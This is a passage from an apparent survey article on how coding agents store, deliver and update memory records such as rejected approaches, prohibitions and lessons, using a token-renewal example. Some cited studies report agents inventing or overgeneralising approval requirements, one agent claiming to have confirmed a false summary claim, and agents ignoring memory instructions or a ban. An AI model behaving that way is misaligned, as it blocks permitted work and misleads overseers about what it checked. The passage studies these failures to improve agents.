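The simplest protection is to keep the user's original wording in context instead of relying on the summary. *RECAP* (2026), which trains agents to work through compaction, keeps the original task prompt word for word and adds the summary after it. This would have protected all three ProgramBench rules, but not a rule that the user adds later in the session. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Mistral Vibe covers this case too by putting the user's earlier messages back beside the summary when it compacts.

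Wang and colleagues tried keeping constraints in a separate list for CONPACT. A small model reads each user message and adds any constraint to the list, and the program running the agent appends the list to every summary. Between 90% and 95% of the constraints survived. On two-option questions that tested whether a model would follow them, scores rose from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

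But that list includes only what users write, so it would contain a user's ban on 24-hour tokens but not the agent's own discovery that a timer makes exports fail. The agent has to save such discoveries outside its context as it makes them, rather than at the end of the session, and something has to put them back into its context after compaction.

*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) tested this with ten invented facts, such as a code for a build freeze. The agent read them once in a file that was then unavailable for the rest of the session. When the facts existed only in the conversation, they were lost at the first summary and were missing from 106 of 108 summaries. When a program added them again from a store after each compaction, they reached the agent all 138 times. The facts were unrelated to the agent's work, so there was little reason for a summary to include them. A reason for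 rejecting the timer might survive summarization more often.

### Records the agent doesn't think to look for

After a record is stored, the agent still has to find it. Many memory systems use similarity search, which converts the query and every record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The search then returns the few records closest to the query.

If the developer asks the agent to remove the pause when a token expires, the agent might search the store for "pause when token expires". The record it needs is "Background timer rejected, 2 of 20 exports lost a token in use". Dozens of other records about signing in may also mention tokens, and some of those will match the search more closely. Searching for "problems with renewing tokens on a timer" would probably work, but the agent would only search for that if it already suspected a problem.

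In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, agents searched for the design or earlier decisions only when told what compaction had removed. TC gives the agent an explanation of what was removed and a tool for searching the full history. In 35 runs, agents used the tool 37 times, and eight of those searches were about the design or earlier decisions. Six returned the original plan, and in five of those cases the agent adopted it at once. When the researchers removed the explanation but left the tool, agents again made 37 searches, mostly for exact commands and outputs, and none were about the design or the decision.

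Sometimes an agent doesn't search its memory at all. In one of Saha's runs, the memory store contained four notes about the code the agent had to change, and the agent had search tools and instructions to use them. It made no memory calls in 114 turns. This was a single run, but the result is consistent with five others in which the agent had the same tools and an empty store, and saved at most one note. Agents also seem to rarely open policy files unless something makes them.

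### Forbidding records

Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, studied what a memory store would have to show an agent for the agent to suspect that a forbidding record exists, meaning one that is no longer active and would make the answer wrong if used. For example, if a user plans a Saturday hike and then cancels it, the plan becomes a forbidding record for a question about the weekend, and the cancellation is the evidence that marks it as one.

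This is narrower than a negative record. An old note that recommends the timer would become a forbidding record once the team switched to inline renewal. The ban on 24-hour tokens would not count as one, because it is still in force. But the difficulty is similar, since the agent has to suspect that something in the store rules out the obvious answer.

The test has 148 questions, and a model answers each one using three versions of the same memory store. One question is what to expect on the user's next trip to the Brazilian Carnival. In one version the trip is still on, in another the user has cancelled it, and in the third there is no trip. The wording is the same each time, so the model can't guess the answer from the question.

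Before it retrieves anything, the model sees only a short overview of the store. It gives the number of active, replaced, retracted and expired records, along with attribute names such as "trip_plan", but not their contents. It lists which attributes have replaced records, but gives only totals for retracted and expired ones. The model then estimates how likely the store is to contain a record that forbids something.

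Mullick and Tüzün compared five language models with a simple lookup, which takes the highest similarity between the question and any listed name. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a store with a forbidding record higher than one without, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Names listed for replaced records only | Names listed for retracted and expired records too |
|---|---|---|
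| Name lookup | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.84 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.85 | Not tested |
| Opus 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The three stronger models beat the lookup only because they also used the counts. On replaced records, which the overview names, the lookup scored 0.92 and those models scored 0.93 to 0.94, a difference too small to show which is better. Naming the retracted and expired records as well helped every method the researchers tested this way, so improving the overview helped about as much as using a better model.

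These lists averaged only 2.6 names. When the researchers padded them to 60, the lookup's score fell from 0.92 to 0.74, while Luna's and Sol's scores fell by only 0.06 to 0.07. A project with hundreds of rejected approaches might therefore need a model to go through the names.

### What memory systems fail to show

In those tests, the researchers wrote the overview from the correct answers. Real memory systems gave the models much less to work with:

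- FR-Bank, the researchers' own system, marked 5,968 of its 18,936 entries as out of date, when only about 102 were. It also kept an obsolete statement as active after 72% of replacements.
- Mem0 overwrites a record when it changes. In the search results that the researchers examined, the only remaining sign was the date of the update, although Mem0 also has a history function that they did not try.
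- A-MEM creates links between notes, but in the researchers' setup, none of its 23,186 links led to an actual note.
- Graphiti marked only 13 of 34 forbidding records as invalid, and had never stored another 11.

With an overview based on FR-Bank's own markings, scores on a larger set of questions fell from 0.82 to 0.71 for Haiku 4.5, and from 0.75 to 0.59 for the name lookup. Overwriting is particularly bad for rejected approaches. If a store replaces "renew tokens on a timer" with "renew tokens inline", no record remains that anyone used a timer.

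Search had similar gaps. In a test of 104 questions, each with a stored record that forbade something, a similarity search returning five records found the forbidding record for 54. The researchers then added a step that matched attribute names to the question and fetched the inactive records under those names. This raised the number found to 85 and the average number of records returned from 5.0 to about 5.5. Letting a model decide when to use the extra step did not change the number found. Keeping only the newest record for each attribute did worse than the similarity search alone and missed all 26 retracted plans.

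All the stores were synthetic and described the lives of 40 invented people, and the study didn't test whether finding more of these records led to better answers. Even so, a software team could borrow the idea with little effort. Its context file could list the subjects on which the team has rejected something, such as "token renewal" or "export format", while the details stay in the store. An agent working on token renewal would then see that subject on the list and could look up the details.

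### Four ways to deliver a record

| Delivery | What brings the record to the agent | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always loaded | The start of a session | Before any planning | Takes up context even when irrelevant |
| Searched on request | The agent's own decision to search | When the agent thinks of it, if ever | The agent may not suspect that the record exists |
| Triggered by a file | The agent opening or editing a file linked to the record | Once the agent reaches that code | The new approach may go in a different file |
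| Checked before an action | An edit, command or commit that is about to happen | After the agent has chosen, but before the change takes effect | Late, and something has to match the action to the record |

Loading every record at the start is the most reliable way to reach the agent in time, but it doesn't scale well. If a one-line record takes 40 tokens, 300 of them take 12,000, or 6% of a 200,000-token context window. Irrelevant records can also distract the agent, as irrelevant lessons did in Lindenbauer and colleagues' experiment. The program running the agent should also reload the records after compaction, because otherwise the agent loses any that are missing from the summary.

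Searching for records on request takes up no context until the agent needs it. It works best when the agent already knows to search, for instance because a brief rule against an approach in the context file gives the number of a longer record.

Triggers show the agent a note without the agent having to look for it. In Saha's system, each note appears under set conditions, such as when the agent touches a certain file, mentions a certain function, or is about to run a command. A program checks these conditions without calling a model. It shows a note once, then again if compaction has happened since, and adds a warning if the file has changed since the note was written.

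Saha, who built the system, tested its triggers in two runs on Apache Camel, a large open-source project. A note attached to one file appeared when the agent first touched that file, about 20 seconds into one run and seven minutes into the other. There were no false alarms. But all 12 runs in the study finished the task, with or without notes, so the experiment doesn't show that the notes helped.

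A trigger that fires when the agent opens a file is better than one that fires on an edit. An agent asked to remove the pause will read the renewal code before it settles on a timer, so a note shown when it opens that code can still affect its plan. By the time it edits the file, it may have planned the whole change around the timer.

A check before an action comes later still, but it has the advantage over the other three that the agent has already proposed something specific. A program can use that proposal as its query, searching for "background timer for token renewal" instead of "pause when token expires", so the agent doesn't have to suspect that a relevant record exists. The check has to look at the content of the change, not just at which file it affects.

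Different records therefore suit different methods. The ban on 24-hour tokens belongs in the context file because it is short and applies wherever the agent might change a token's lifetime, which could be in the login server's settings rather than the renewal code. The record of the timer's failure concerns one part of the code, so it can appear when the agent opens that part. A check before the action is most useful for mistakes that would be serious or hard to undo.

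### How PROJECTMEM does it

PROJECTMEM, the memory tool for coding agents by Malo and Qiu, combines a file-based lookup with a check before the action. They published it in June 2026 and revised it in September. It keeps a text file to which it only ever adds events, of five types:

- An issue is a problem that somebody has found.
- An attempt is a try at fixing it, along with the outcome.
- A fix is a confirmed solution, which closes the issue.
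- A decision is a choice about the design or the product, and can replace an earlier decision.
- A note is anything else worth keeping, such as a detail of the setup.

Plans go in a separate file, which would be a natural place for a postponed option. In simplified form, the log for the token-renewal case might look like this:

```
issue     Long exports sign users out           src/auth/renewal.ts
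attempt   Background timer, 2 of 20 exports
          lost a token in use (failed)          src/auth/renewal.ts
fix       Renew after a request fails           src/auth/renewal.ts
decision  24-hour tokens are against
          security policy                       src/auth/renewal.ts
```

After every new event, a program rebuilds a summary from the log for agents to read at the start of a session. The summary lists every issue with its fix and its three most recent failed or partial attempts, every decision still in force, and the ten most recent notes. The program selects these entries by fixed rules, without a model, so a ban can't be left out because a model rated it unimportant. But if somebody records the ban on 24-hour tokens as a note, it disappears from the summary after ten more notes, whereas a ban recorded as a decision stays until another decision replaces it.

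Before editing a file, the agent is supposed to call a check with the file's path. The check reports failed attempts from the past 30 days and lists the three most recent. It also reports any recent revert, frequent changes to the file, and the latest decision about it from the same period. Open issues and records that may be out of date are included whatever their age. The median check took about 79 milliseconds on a test log of 1,500 events, so running one before every edit would add little delay.

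Suppose the timer failed on 11 March, and on 25 March a developer asks the agent to remove the pause. The agent runs the check for `renewal.ts` and learns that a background timer made two exports fail. If the developer asks on 25 April instead, the check no longer returns the timer failure, although the summary still includes it. If the agent puts the timer in a new file, `timer.ts`, and checks only that file, it gets no warning on either date, because the check reports only past failures in that file and doesn't examine the proposed change.

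The check also depends on the agent remembering to call it. PROJECTMEM's instructions include this step, but nothing enforces it, and the agent in Saha's run ignored similar instructions for 114 turns. A git hook, a small program that git runs automatically, repeats the check before each commit without relying on the agent, but by then the agent has already written the timer. By default, the hook reports the earlier failures and lets the commit through. A team can run a stricter version that blocks the commit after three or more failed attempts.

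The wording of the warning probably matters too. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) gave agents a second try at real Python bugs that they had failed to fix. Telling them only that an earlier repair had failed made no significant difference. GPT-5.4 mini's fix rate was 12.2 percentage points higher with the transcript of the failed repair than with the bare notice, but this was the only one of twelve comparisons with a clear positive result. PROJECTMEM's warnings fall between the notice and the transcript, because they include whatever the agent wrote about the failed attempt. A note like "2 of 20 exports lost a token in use" gives the agent more to reason about than "Timer failed", which would add little to a bare notice.

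### What PROJECTMEM's self-study can show

Malo and Qiu studied the tool in their own projects. The June version of the paper reported 207 events, mostly notes and decisions, from ten projects over two months. The September revision reports 3,228 events from 27 projects over six months. Of 427 issues that ended with a recorded fix, 86 (20%) had at least one failed attempt before the fix.

The larger study shows that PROJECTMEM can collect negative records during ordinary work and that failed attempts are common enough to give the check something to report. The true share of issues with a failed attempt could exceed 20%, because agents write most of the events and may leave some out.

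The study can't show whether the records prevented any mistakes. An agent that failed once and then found a fix might never have tried the failed approach again, even without a warning. To measure prevention, researchers would have to give agents the same tasks with and without the check and count how often they repeated a recorded failure. Malo and Qiu say they haven't measured this, and they propose a benchmark for it. The study also can't show how well other teams would keep their logs, because its only users were the developers.

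## When a lesson is applied too broadly

Even when an agent sees a record in time, the record can do harm if it is too broad. For example, the rule "never renew tokens on a timer" can keep an agent from using a timer on a service where one would work well.

### Nogoods

Constraint solving, a branch of computer science, can describe this mistake exactly. A constraint solver is a program that looks for a combination of choices that satisfies every rule of a problem, such as fitting a school's classes into its rooms and hours. When it hits a dead end, it can store a nogood, a set of conditions that cannot all hold in any solution. It then skips every combination that contains the whole set but can still try combinations that contain only part of it.

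Writing the timer's failure as a nogood requires more detail about how the exports run. Suppose each export uses several workers, which are programs that run at the same time and share one login token. Each worker renews the token on a timer, between two of its own requests, and the renewal can cancel the old token while another worker is using it.

Either of two changes would prevent this. If every worker had its own token, a renewal could never cancel a token that another worker was using. The workers could also use a lock, which here makes a renewal wait until no request is under way and holds back new requests until it finishes. The race therefore needs three conditions:

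{timer renewal, shared token, no lock}

| Token | Lock | Effect of a timer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | No | Can cancel a token in use | 2 of 20 test exports failed |
| Shared | Yes | Renews while no request is under way | Reasoning only |
| One per worker | No | Each worker cancels only its own unused token | Reasoning only |
| One per worker | Yes | As above, with an unnecessary wait | Reasoning only |

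Dropping the last two conditions leaves {timer renewal}, or "never renew on a timer". This rule forbids the combinations in all four rows, but the evidence counts against only the first. A record is overgeneralised if it forbids a combination of conditions that its evidence gives no reason to rule out. Dropping a yes-or-no condition doubles the number of forbidden combinations, so dropping two raises the number from one to four.

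Dropping a condition is sometimes right. The developer ran the trial in March, but the record doesn't need to apply only to March. Shorter nogoods are also more useful because they rule out more, and a record that kept every detail of the trial would never apply again. But a solver drops a condition only after proving that the remaining ones still conflict, and a developer rarely has such a proof.

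The developer can instead change one condition, for example by adding a lock, and repeat the test. If one export in ten fails without a lock, 20 exports in a row would succeed 12% of the time even if the lock had no effect. It takes 29 successful exports in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

This definition suits failed attempts but not prohibitions, because whoever issues a prohibition sets its scope. An agent can apply the ban on 24-hour tokens without overgeneralising, even if nobody has tested one. It would overgeneralise the ban by refusing to change a token's lifetime at all.

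### How lessons lose their conditions

A model that writes lessons is often told only whether a session succeeded or failed, so it has to guess which action caused that result and under what conditions. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judging model traced 184 of the failures (52%) to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 of these the item was wrong, and in 41 it was sound but the agent applied it outside its scope.

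One incorrect rule written by ExpeL left out a necessary condition. In ALFWorld, a household simulation, an agent told to look at an object under a lamp has to hold the object, but the rule also allowed the object to be on the surface beside the lamp. In one of the runs used to write the rule, a pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several steps, and the task ended only when the agent picked it up. A later agent followed the rule, lit a lamp beside a vase, declared the task finished and failed.

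A model can also attribute a failure to the wrong step. In an example from *PEARL* (2026), a method for training agents, the agent began both successful and failed runs by looking up the same technical specification. The failed runs went wrong later, when the agent checked whether a sender was a sibling but ignored the receivers. *PEARL* avoids penalising behaviour that also occurs in successful runs. A memory system could make the same check before it stores a warning, although this can't protect a sound approach that hasn't yet worked in any run.

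Sometimes none of the agent's steps caused the failure. For example, a correct renewal will fail if the login server is down. The lesson-writing prompt in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) therefore forbids a failure lesson when the only evidence is that an appropriate action got an unhelpful response.

Many prompts encourage models to write general lessons. In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instruct a model to "Generalize one-off entities, numbers, compounds, and symbols". Their prompt also forbids an empty list, so the model has to produce a lesson even when the attempts don't support a reliable one. The prompt for failed runs in *ExpHarness* (2026) calls for "generalizable insights, not specific values", and a ReasoningBank prompt reproduced in *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) has a similar aim.

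These instructions make sense because a later task will have different names and numbers. But an instruction that removes a customer's name may also remove "shared token" and "no lock", because both look like details of one export. A safer prompt would ask the model to generalise the names, keep the conditions, and write nothing if the evidence is too weak. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* already allows for zero lessons.

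A carefully written record can still mislead. *The Memory Trap* (2026) distinguishes overgeneralising when writing a note from overgeneralising when reading it. When writing, for example, an agent may turn a user's "go ahead, no need to check with me" into a rule never to ask for confirmation. But even if the note keeps the original scope, an agent may infer a broader rule from it while working on another task. An agent that reads about the shared-token race, for instance, might avoid timers everywhere.

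### Restrictions that nothing supports

Some restrictions do not come from a failure. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied summaries that agents write for themselves at compaction. The agents ran on small open-weight models and worked on invented office and coding tasks, each with a list of what was allowed, forbidden or needed approval. After compaction, the next instance of the agent had only the summary and its standing instructions.

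On new tasks, two AI readers confirmed an unsupported restriction in 13 of 1,044 summaries by Qwen3-8B (1.2%) and 26 of 1,094 by gpt-oss-20b (2.4%). The true rates may be higher, because the readers saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged. The labels are also uncertain, since the human reader agreed with the AI readers on 78% of the 60 items that Chu's team checked by hand.

Chu divides unsupported restrictions into invented and overgeneralised ones. In one invented case, a summary required the agent to request approval before publishing a draft on an internal wiki, although publishing there needed no approval and nobody had refused anything. In an overgeneralised case, the system had refused the agent's request to publish to "release notes for version 4.2", which was not a valid target. The summary then required approval for publishing release notes in general. On the development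 tasks, 63 of 64 unsupported restrictions were invented, but on two sets of new tasks, 59 of 76 were overgeneralised.

Removing a restriction did not reliably undo its effect. On the development tasks, replacing the restriction with neutral text reduced the number of runs in which the agent asked for confirmation from 251 to 151 of 256. But in the main planned test, on new tasks, the number did not change significantly (126 to 119 of 148). For the overgeneralised restrictions, removal made almost no difference (197 to 190 of 236), while stating the true permission reduced the number to 48.

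The likely reason is that the agent still didn't know which target was allowed. This suggests replacing an overgeneralised record with a correct one instead of just deleting it. If a team deletes "never renew on a timer", the next agent may build the version that failed. Corrections also need testing, because stating the true permission increased rule violations in some of Chu's tests.

Most of the development restrictions seem to have started before the summary. In 46 of the 64 cases, the agent had already guessed that the action might need approval, and its standing instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced this with a sentence that required approval only when the rules or the user's request called for it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for required approvals about as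 often as before. The new sentence works only if someone has written down every required approval.

A false entry matters because agents tend to act on what a summary contains. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure, and in 29 of them the action carried out a specific summary entry. In Woolford and Suzuki's case, 12 of the 35 agents using Pi's default summary checked some claim in it, nearly always one about trailing spaces. They treated its false claim that the direct fix was impossible as settled, and one agent wrote that it had confirmed this earlier.

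### Tracing a failure to a decision

One remedy is to find the decision that caused a failure before writing the lesson. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to trace a failure back through the agent's reasoning. A failure at step 15 may come from a decision at step 3, so the model distinguishes between the immediate trigger, the recent decisions that made the failure possible, and the root cause.

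Suppose an online purchase fails at checkout. The immediate cause is an error message, but the root cause is that the agent never checked whether the account had a payment method. The resulting lesson has a trigger (checkout fails), steps (check for a payment method and add one if there isn't one) and sometimes a warning, such as not to just retry. It also includes the ID of the session it came from. For the timer, the immediate cause would be a cancelled token, and the root cause would be renewing a shared token without coordinating the workers. That lesson would still allow a timer with a lock.

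Fang and colleagues tested the system on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The success rate on tasks the system had not learned from rose from 69.6% to 73.2%. The share of scenarios in which the agent solved every variant of a task, usually three, rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. Among the 21 hardest scenarios, it rose from 4 (19.1%) to 10 (47.6%).

The researchers did not test the system without the search for causes, so it is unclear how much that search contributed to these gains. The results also depended heavily on how lessons were retrieved. When a simple similarity search took lessons from only the three closest past tasks, the agent solved 66.7% of tasks, slightly fewer than with no memory.

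The system also brings back some of the risk it is meant to reduce. Before lessons are grouped, a model removes names and context from the descriptions of the subtasks they came from. After grouping, it merges overlapping lessons within each group. This is harmless when the subtasks are logging in to two similar apps. But if "renew a shared token" and "renew a worker's own token" both become "renew a token", the model may merge lessons that should stay separate.

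A supposed root cause is a guess until somebody tests it. *Trace2Skill* (2026) requires the model to make a minimal fix and check the new output against the correct answer before it writes a lesson, and to revise its diagnosis if the output is still wrong. For the timer, that would mean adding a lock and running the exports again. This check is the best protection against blaming the wrong decision, but it needs a reliable test, and testing reliably for an intermittent race takes many runs.

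### Keeping the evidence with the lesson

When nobody can test the cause in advance, a later agent can check the lesson before relying on it. Lee and colleagues built a system called WikiTrace for this purpose. Each lesson states what to do, when it applies and when it does not, and links to a summary of the session it came from and to the full trajectory. A lesson about the timer could look like this:

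```
Lesson: Don't renew a token on a timer while another worker may use it.
Applies: workers share a token and have no lock.
Does not apply: each worker has its own token, or renewal takes a lock.
Source: session 0311 (failed)
```

The agent receives every lesson at the start of a task. Its instructions tell it to open the source if a lesson lacks a necessary detail, came from a failed session or contradicts another lesson, and to look again whenever an action fails.

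The researchers compared WikiTrace with an agent that had the same lessons, including the statements of when they applied, but no links and no instruction to check them. They tested both with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments, crafting in Minecraft and customer service.

| Memory | Average score | Failures on tasks usually solved without memory |
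|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons with their scope | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| The same lessons, linked to evidence | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The 9.7% comes from rerunning the agent without memory, since an agent sometimes fails a task it usually solves. The difference between the last two rows shows the combined effect of being able to check the evidence and being told to do so. It doesn't measure how much the scope statements helped, because both agents had them. Linking the evidence also halved the failures that the judging model attributed to wrong or out-of-scope lessons, from 26 to 13.

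In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed session ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent with links opened the successful session, saw that the procedure worked and completed the task. The agent without links followed the wrong lesson and failed.

Lessons from failed sessions were useful but risky. In the crafting and science tasks, both agents did better with these lessons alone than with lessons from successful sessions alone, and best with both kinds. But with only lessons from failed sessions and no links, the agent failed 9.3% of the crafting tasks that it usually solved without memory. Links reduced this to 7.1%, and reduced the equivalent figure for the science tasks from 9.4% to 8.9%.

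WikiTrace cost 17% more per task than using the lessons alone, which is modest for the gain. However, loading every lesson at once would not suit a project with thousands of them.

BEAM, a system by Xu and colleagues, chooses which lessons to show by estimating how useful each one is for a particular task, so a lesson can rank highly for one task and poorly for another. A small model produces two numbers, α for evidence that the lesson helps and β for evidence that it doesn't, and the expected usefulness is α/(α + β). With no evidence, both are 1 and the estimate is 0.5.

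Suppose, for simplicity, that each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. A lesson that helped in its only trial would score 2/3, or 0.67, while one that helped in 97 of 100 trials would score 98/102, or 0.96. A plain success rate would rank the first lesson higher, at 100% to 97%.

BEAM also reruns each task with one retrieved lesson left out at a time, which shows whether that lesson changed the result. On five sets of exam questions and programming problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 53.4% with BEAM, 48.2% without memory and 49.5% with the best competing system. A short question takes little work to rerun, but rerunning a session without the timer record might mean building the faulty timer again, so this method suits lessons that take little work to test.

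### What tabu search adds

Tabu search, which Fred Glover introduced in 1986, uses broad bans on purpose. It solves problems such as planning delivery routes by starting with a complete plan and repeatedly making the best available small change. When every small change would make the plan worse, the search has to make one anyway to have a chance of finding a better plan. Without a memory, it might undo that change in the next step and keep returning to the same plans.

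To prevent this, the search forbids reversing a recent change for a set number of steps. If it has just moved a bakery's delivery from van 2 to van 1, it might forbid moving it back for seven steps. The search stores only "bakery in van 2" because that takes much less memory than storing every complete plan, but the ban then also rules out many plans it has never tried. The damage is limited because the ban expires after the seven steps, and the search ignores it earlier if the forbidden change would produce a better plan than any found so far.

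A team could apply both ideas to a broad ban based on weak evidence. The ban might last 20 sessions, after which someone narrows or renews it. The team could also let an agent propose an exception if it has evidence that a new version of the rejected approach would work.

Other parts of the method don't carry over. A route planner can calculate the exact length of a new plan before accepting it, but an agent has to build the timer to learn how well it works. Even then, if one export in ten fails, there is a 59% chance that five test exports will all succeed and the agent will lift the ban by mistake. An arbitrary limit on how long a ban lasts does little harm in route planning, where a repeated step wastes a fraction of a second, but the race will still be there after the twentieth session.

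Neither rule should apply to the security team's ban on 24-hour tokens, because a 24-hour token would beat the best fix so far if judged only on technical measures.

### When a broad ban is worth it

A broad ban can be easier to check than a narrow one. A program can easily search the renewal code for a timer, but finding out whether workers share a token may require reading settings in several places. A flat ban also gives the agent no conditions to misjudge, though the agent may still disobey it, as the case of the agent that kept training for 100 epochs shows.

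The value formula shows when these advantages outweigh the cost. As before, suppose an agent would build the faulty timer in one session in 100. A narrow record prevents this 41% of the time and wrongly blocks a good timer in one session in 2,000. A program enforces delivery of the broad ban, which raises prevention to 51%, but the ban blocks a good timer in one session in 250. Ignoring the small cost of reading, the average savings are:

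| Cost of a retry | Loss from blocking a good timer | Narrow record, minutes saved per session | Broad ban, minutes saved per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2 hours | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| 100 hours | 2 hours | 24.5 | 30.2 |
| 6 hours | 10 hours | 1.17 | −0.56 |

With a two-hour loss, the broad ban becomes the better choice once a retry wastes about seven hours. The figures are invented, but the same reasoning supports a flat ban on, say, running an untested command against the live customer database, where one repeat could destroy data. It also means a broad ban can do more harm than good when it blocks something the team badly needs.

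In the timer example, a team can get most of both benefits by making the check broader than the ban. A program can flag any timer in the renewal code and show the agent the full record, which forbids only a timer with a shared token and no lock. If each worker in a service has its own token, the agent spends a minute reading the record and can still build the timer.

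## When a prohibition is out of date

A correctly scoped record can still become wrong if the facts behind it change. For example, the security team might relax its policy in June, but the context file may still contain the ban on 24-hour tokens in December.

### Stale, or wrong from the start

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, calls a memory stale when the current version of its source withdraws what the memory states. Suppose the ban on 24-hour tokens links to version 3 of the security policy, and version 4 drops the limit. The record is now stale, although the link still leads to its true source. An agent can't discover this by rereading the record, because the text hasn't changed since the ban applied.

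Some records were wrong when they were written, and a check that day would catch them. Only a later check can catch a stale record, because it was correct when written.

Ghimire and Damian measured both problems by comparing the context files of 3,346 open-source projects with the code and its history. They estimate that 2.2% of 41,090 statements about file and folder locations were wrong. About 56% of the wrong statements had been wrong from the start, and the other 44% had become outdated.

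Dependency rules, which state what one part of a program may import from another, are closer to prohibitions. Existing code already broke 33 of 184 rules (18%) when the rules were written, and nearly all 33 stayed broken. One project banned an interface component library that it was removing. The code imported the library in 132 places when the ban began and in 74 at the last check.

A rule like this may still be in force even if existing code breaks it, because it describes what new code should look like. An agent that finds 74 violations shouldn't conclude that the ban has lapsed. Ghimire and Damian suggest that the file state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change, for example "Don't add this library. 74 old imports remain, and we are removing them."

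### How quickly context files go out of date

Ghimire and Damian also tracked 44,732 initially correct statements about paths for a median of 1.7 months. Only 2.6% went stale, half of them within about 20 days of being written. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the stale statements, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The other 39% were still there when tracking ended, a median of 59 days after the path disappeared.

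*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) found references to code that no longer existed in 23.0% of 356 repositories. This is compatible with the 2.2% result, which is a share of individual statements after people had removed false alarms. Treude and Baltes counted repositories with at least one flagged reference, and they used a checker built for other documentation. Before people removed the false alarms, Ghimire and Damian's program also flagged a missing path in 28% of projects.

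Neither study measured how often prohibitions become outdated. People probably fix outdated prohibitions less often than outdated file paths. Someone who moves a folder can see which path to update, and an agent that uses the old path gets an error. But a change to the security policy doesn't alter any file in the project or make any command fail.

### Truth maintenance

In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for its beliefs. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of research on changing beliefs, explains that such a system marks each belief IN if it is currently accepted and OUT if it is not. The system also stores justifications, which link each belief to the beliefs that support it. When a supporting belief goes OUT, the system follows the links and withdraws every belief that has no other valid justification.

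In the token-renewal case, the security team's new policy would have these effects:

| Belief | Justification | Status after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens may last at most one hour | Version 3 of the security policy | OUT |
| Nobody may use 24-hour tokens | The one-hour limit | OUT |
| A timer can cancel a token in use | 2 of 20 test exports failed, and the login server still cancels old tokens | IN |
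| Inline renewal is the best permitted fix | The ban on 24-hour tokens and the fault in the timer | OUT |

A belief marked OUT has no current justification in the system, but it may still be true. Inline renewal may again be the best fix, but the team has to compare it with the 24-hour token first. The new policy might also set a 12-hour limit, so the team can't treat the withdrawal of the old ban as permission.

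The links also keep a ban in force when a second justification still supports it. If a customer's contract also limits tokens to one hour, the ban stays IN when the policy changes. Somebody who deleted the ban on reading the new policy would miss the contract.

A prohibition's justification should be the decision of whoever issued it, not the reason for that decision. If the security team issued a ban because it was worried about stolen laptops, and the company later encrypts every laptop, the agent can point this out, but the ban stays IN until the team withdraws it.

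A withdrawn belief should also stay in the store, because it can still be used to answer questions about the past. *PACMI* (2026) makes this point in applying Doyle's method to agents' memories. People do the same by hand when they mark a decision record "superseded" and keep it.

### Following the links automatically

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tether, a memory that works in a similar way. In one of the paper's simulated histories, an agent checks a software library before publishing it. The library passes because a model it uses passes, and the model passes because its signing key is valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory still contains the true statement that the library passed, and the request doesn't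 mention the key.

Tether stores the result of each check with the exact versions it depends on. Before showing the agent a "passed" result, a program follows these dependencies through the whole store. If any of them has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the result as unsettled and has to check again.

Agents with a memory of separate facts published 62% of the objects whose fault lay in a dependency. With Tether, they published 0.3% and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Discarding every stored result after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. However, Tether can only follow links that it has, and when the dependencies came up in a different session from the check, agents published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the faulty objects.

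Tether withdraws only approvals. A result of "does not pass" stands until somebody repeats the check, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same links could be used to withdraw an outdated rejection. There is no obvious technical obstacle. The ban on 24-hour tokens could be recorded as depending on "security policy, version 3", and a program could mark the ban as unsettled once version 4 appears.

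Somebody also has to find the dependencies, which annotators did in advance for PACMI's tests. *TRACE* (2026) has a model propose many pairs of statements in which the later one might invalidate the earlier, then uses a second step to decide whether it does. The separate check is useful because two statements can share a topic without the later one invalidating the earlier. For example, a discussion about faster token renewal doesn't withdraw a limit on how long tokens last.

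### Which records an agent chooses to check

A link to the source helps only if the agent opens it. An agent with hundreds of records can't open every source before each decision, so Nakayashiki tested which sources agents choose to open.

In the main scenario, an agent advising a business inherits six one-line memories. Sales are falling, and there are five possible actions. One memory concerns a targeted discount. Its source, from day 31, reports that the discount lost customers and prohibits using it again. On day 68 a newer record withdraws that prohibition, but nobody updates the memory. On day 76 the agent chooses two memories whose sources it wants to see. If it chooses the discount memory, it receives both the old source and the correction. On day 79 a competitor cuts prices again, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent has to decide what to do.

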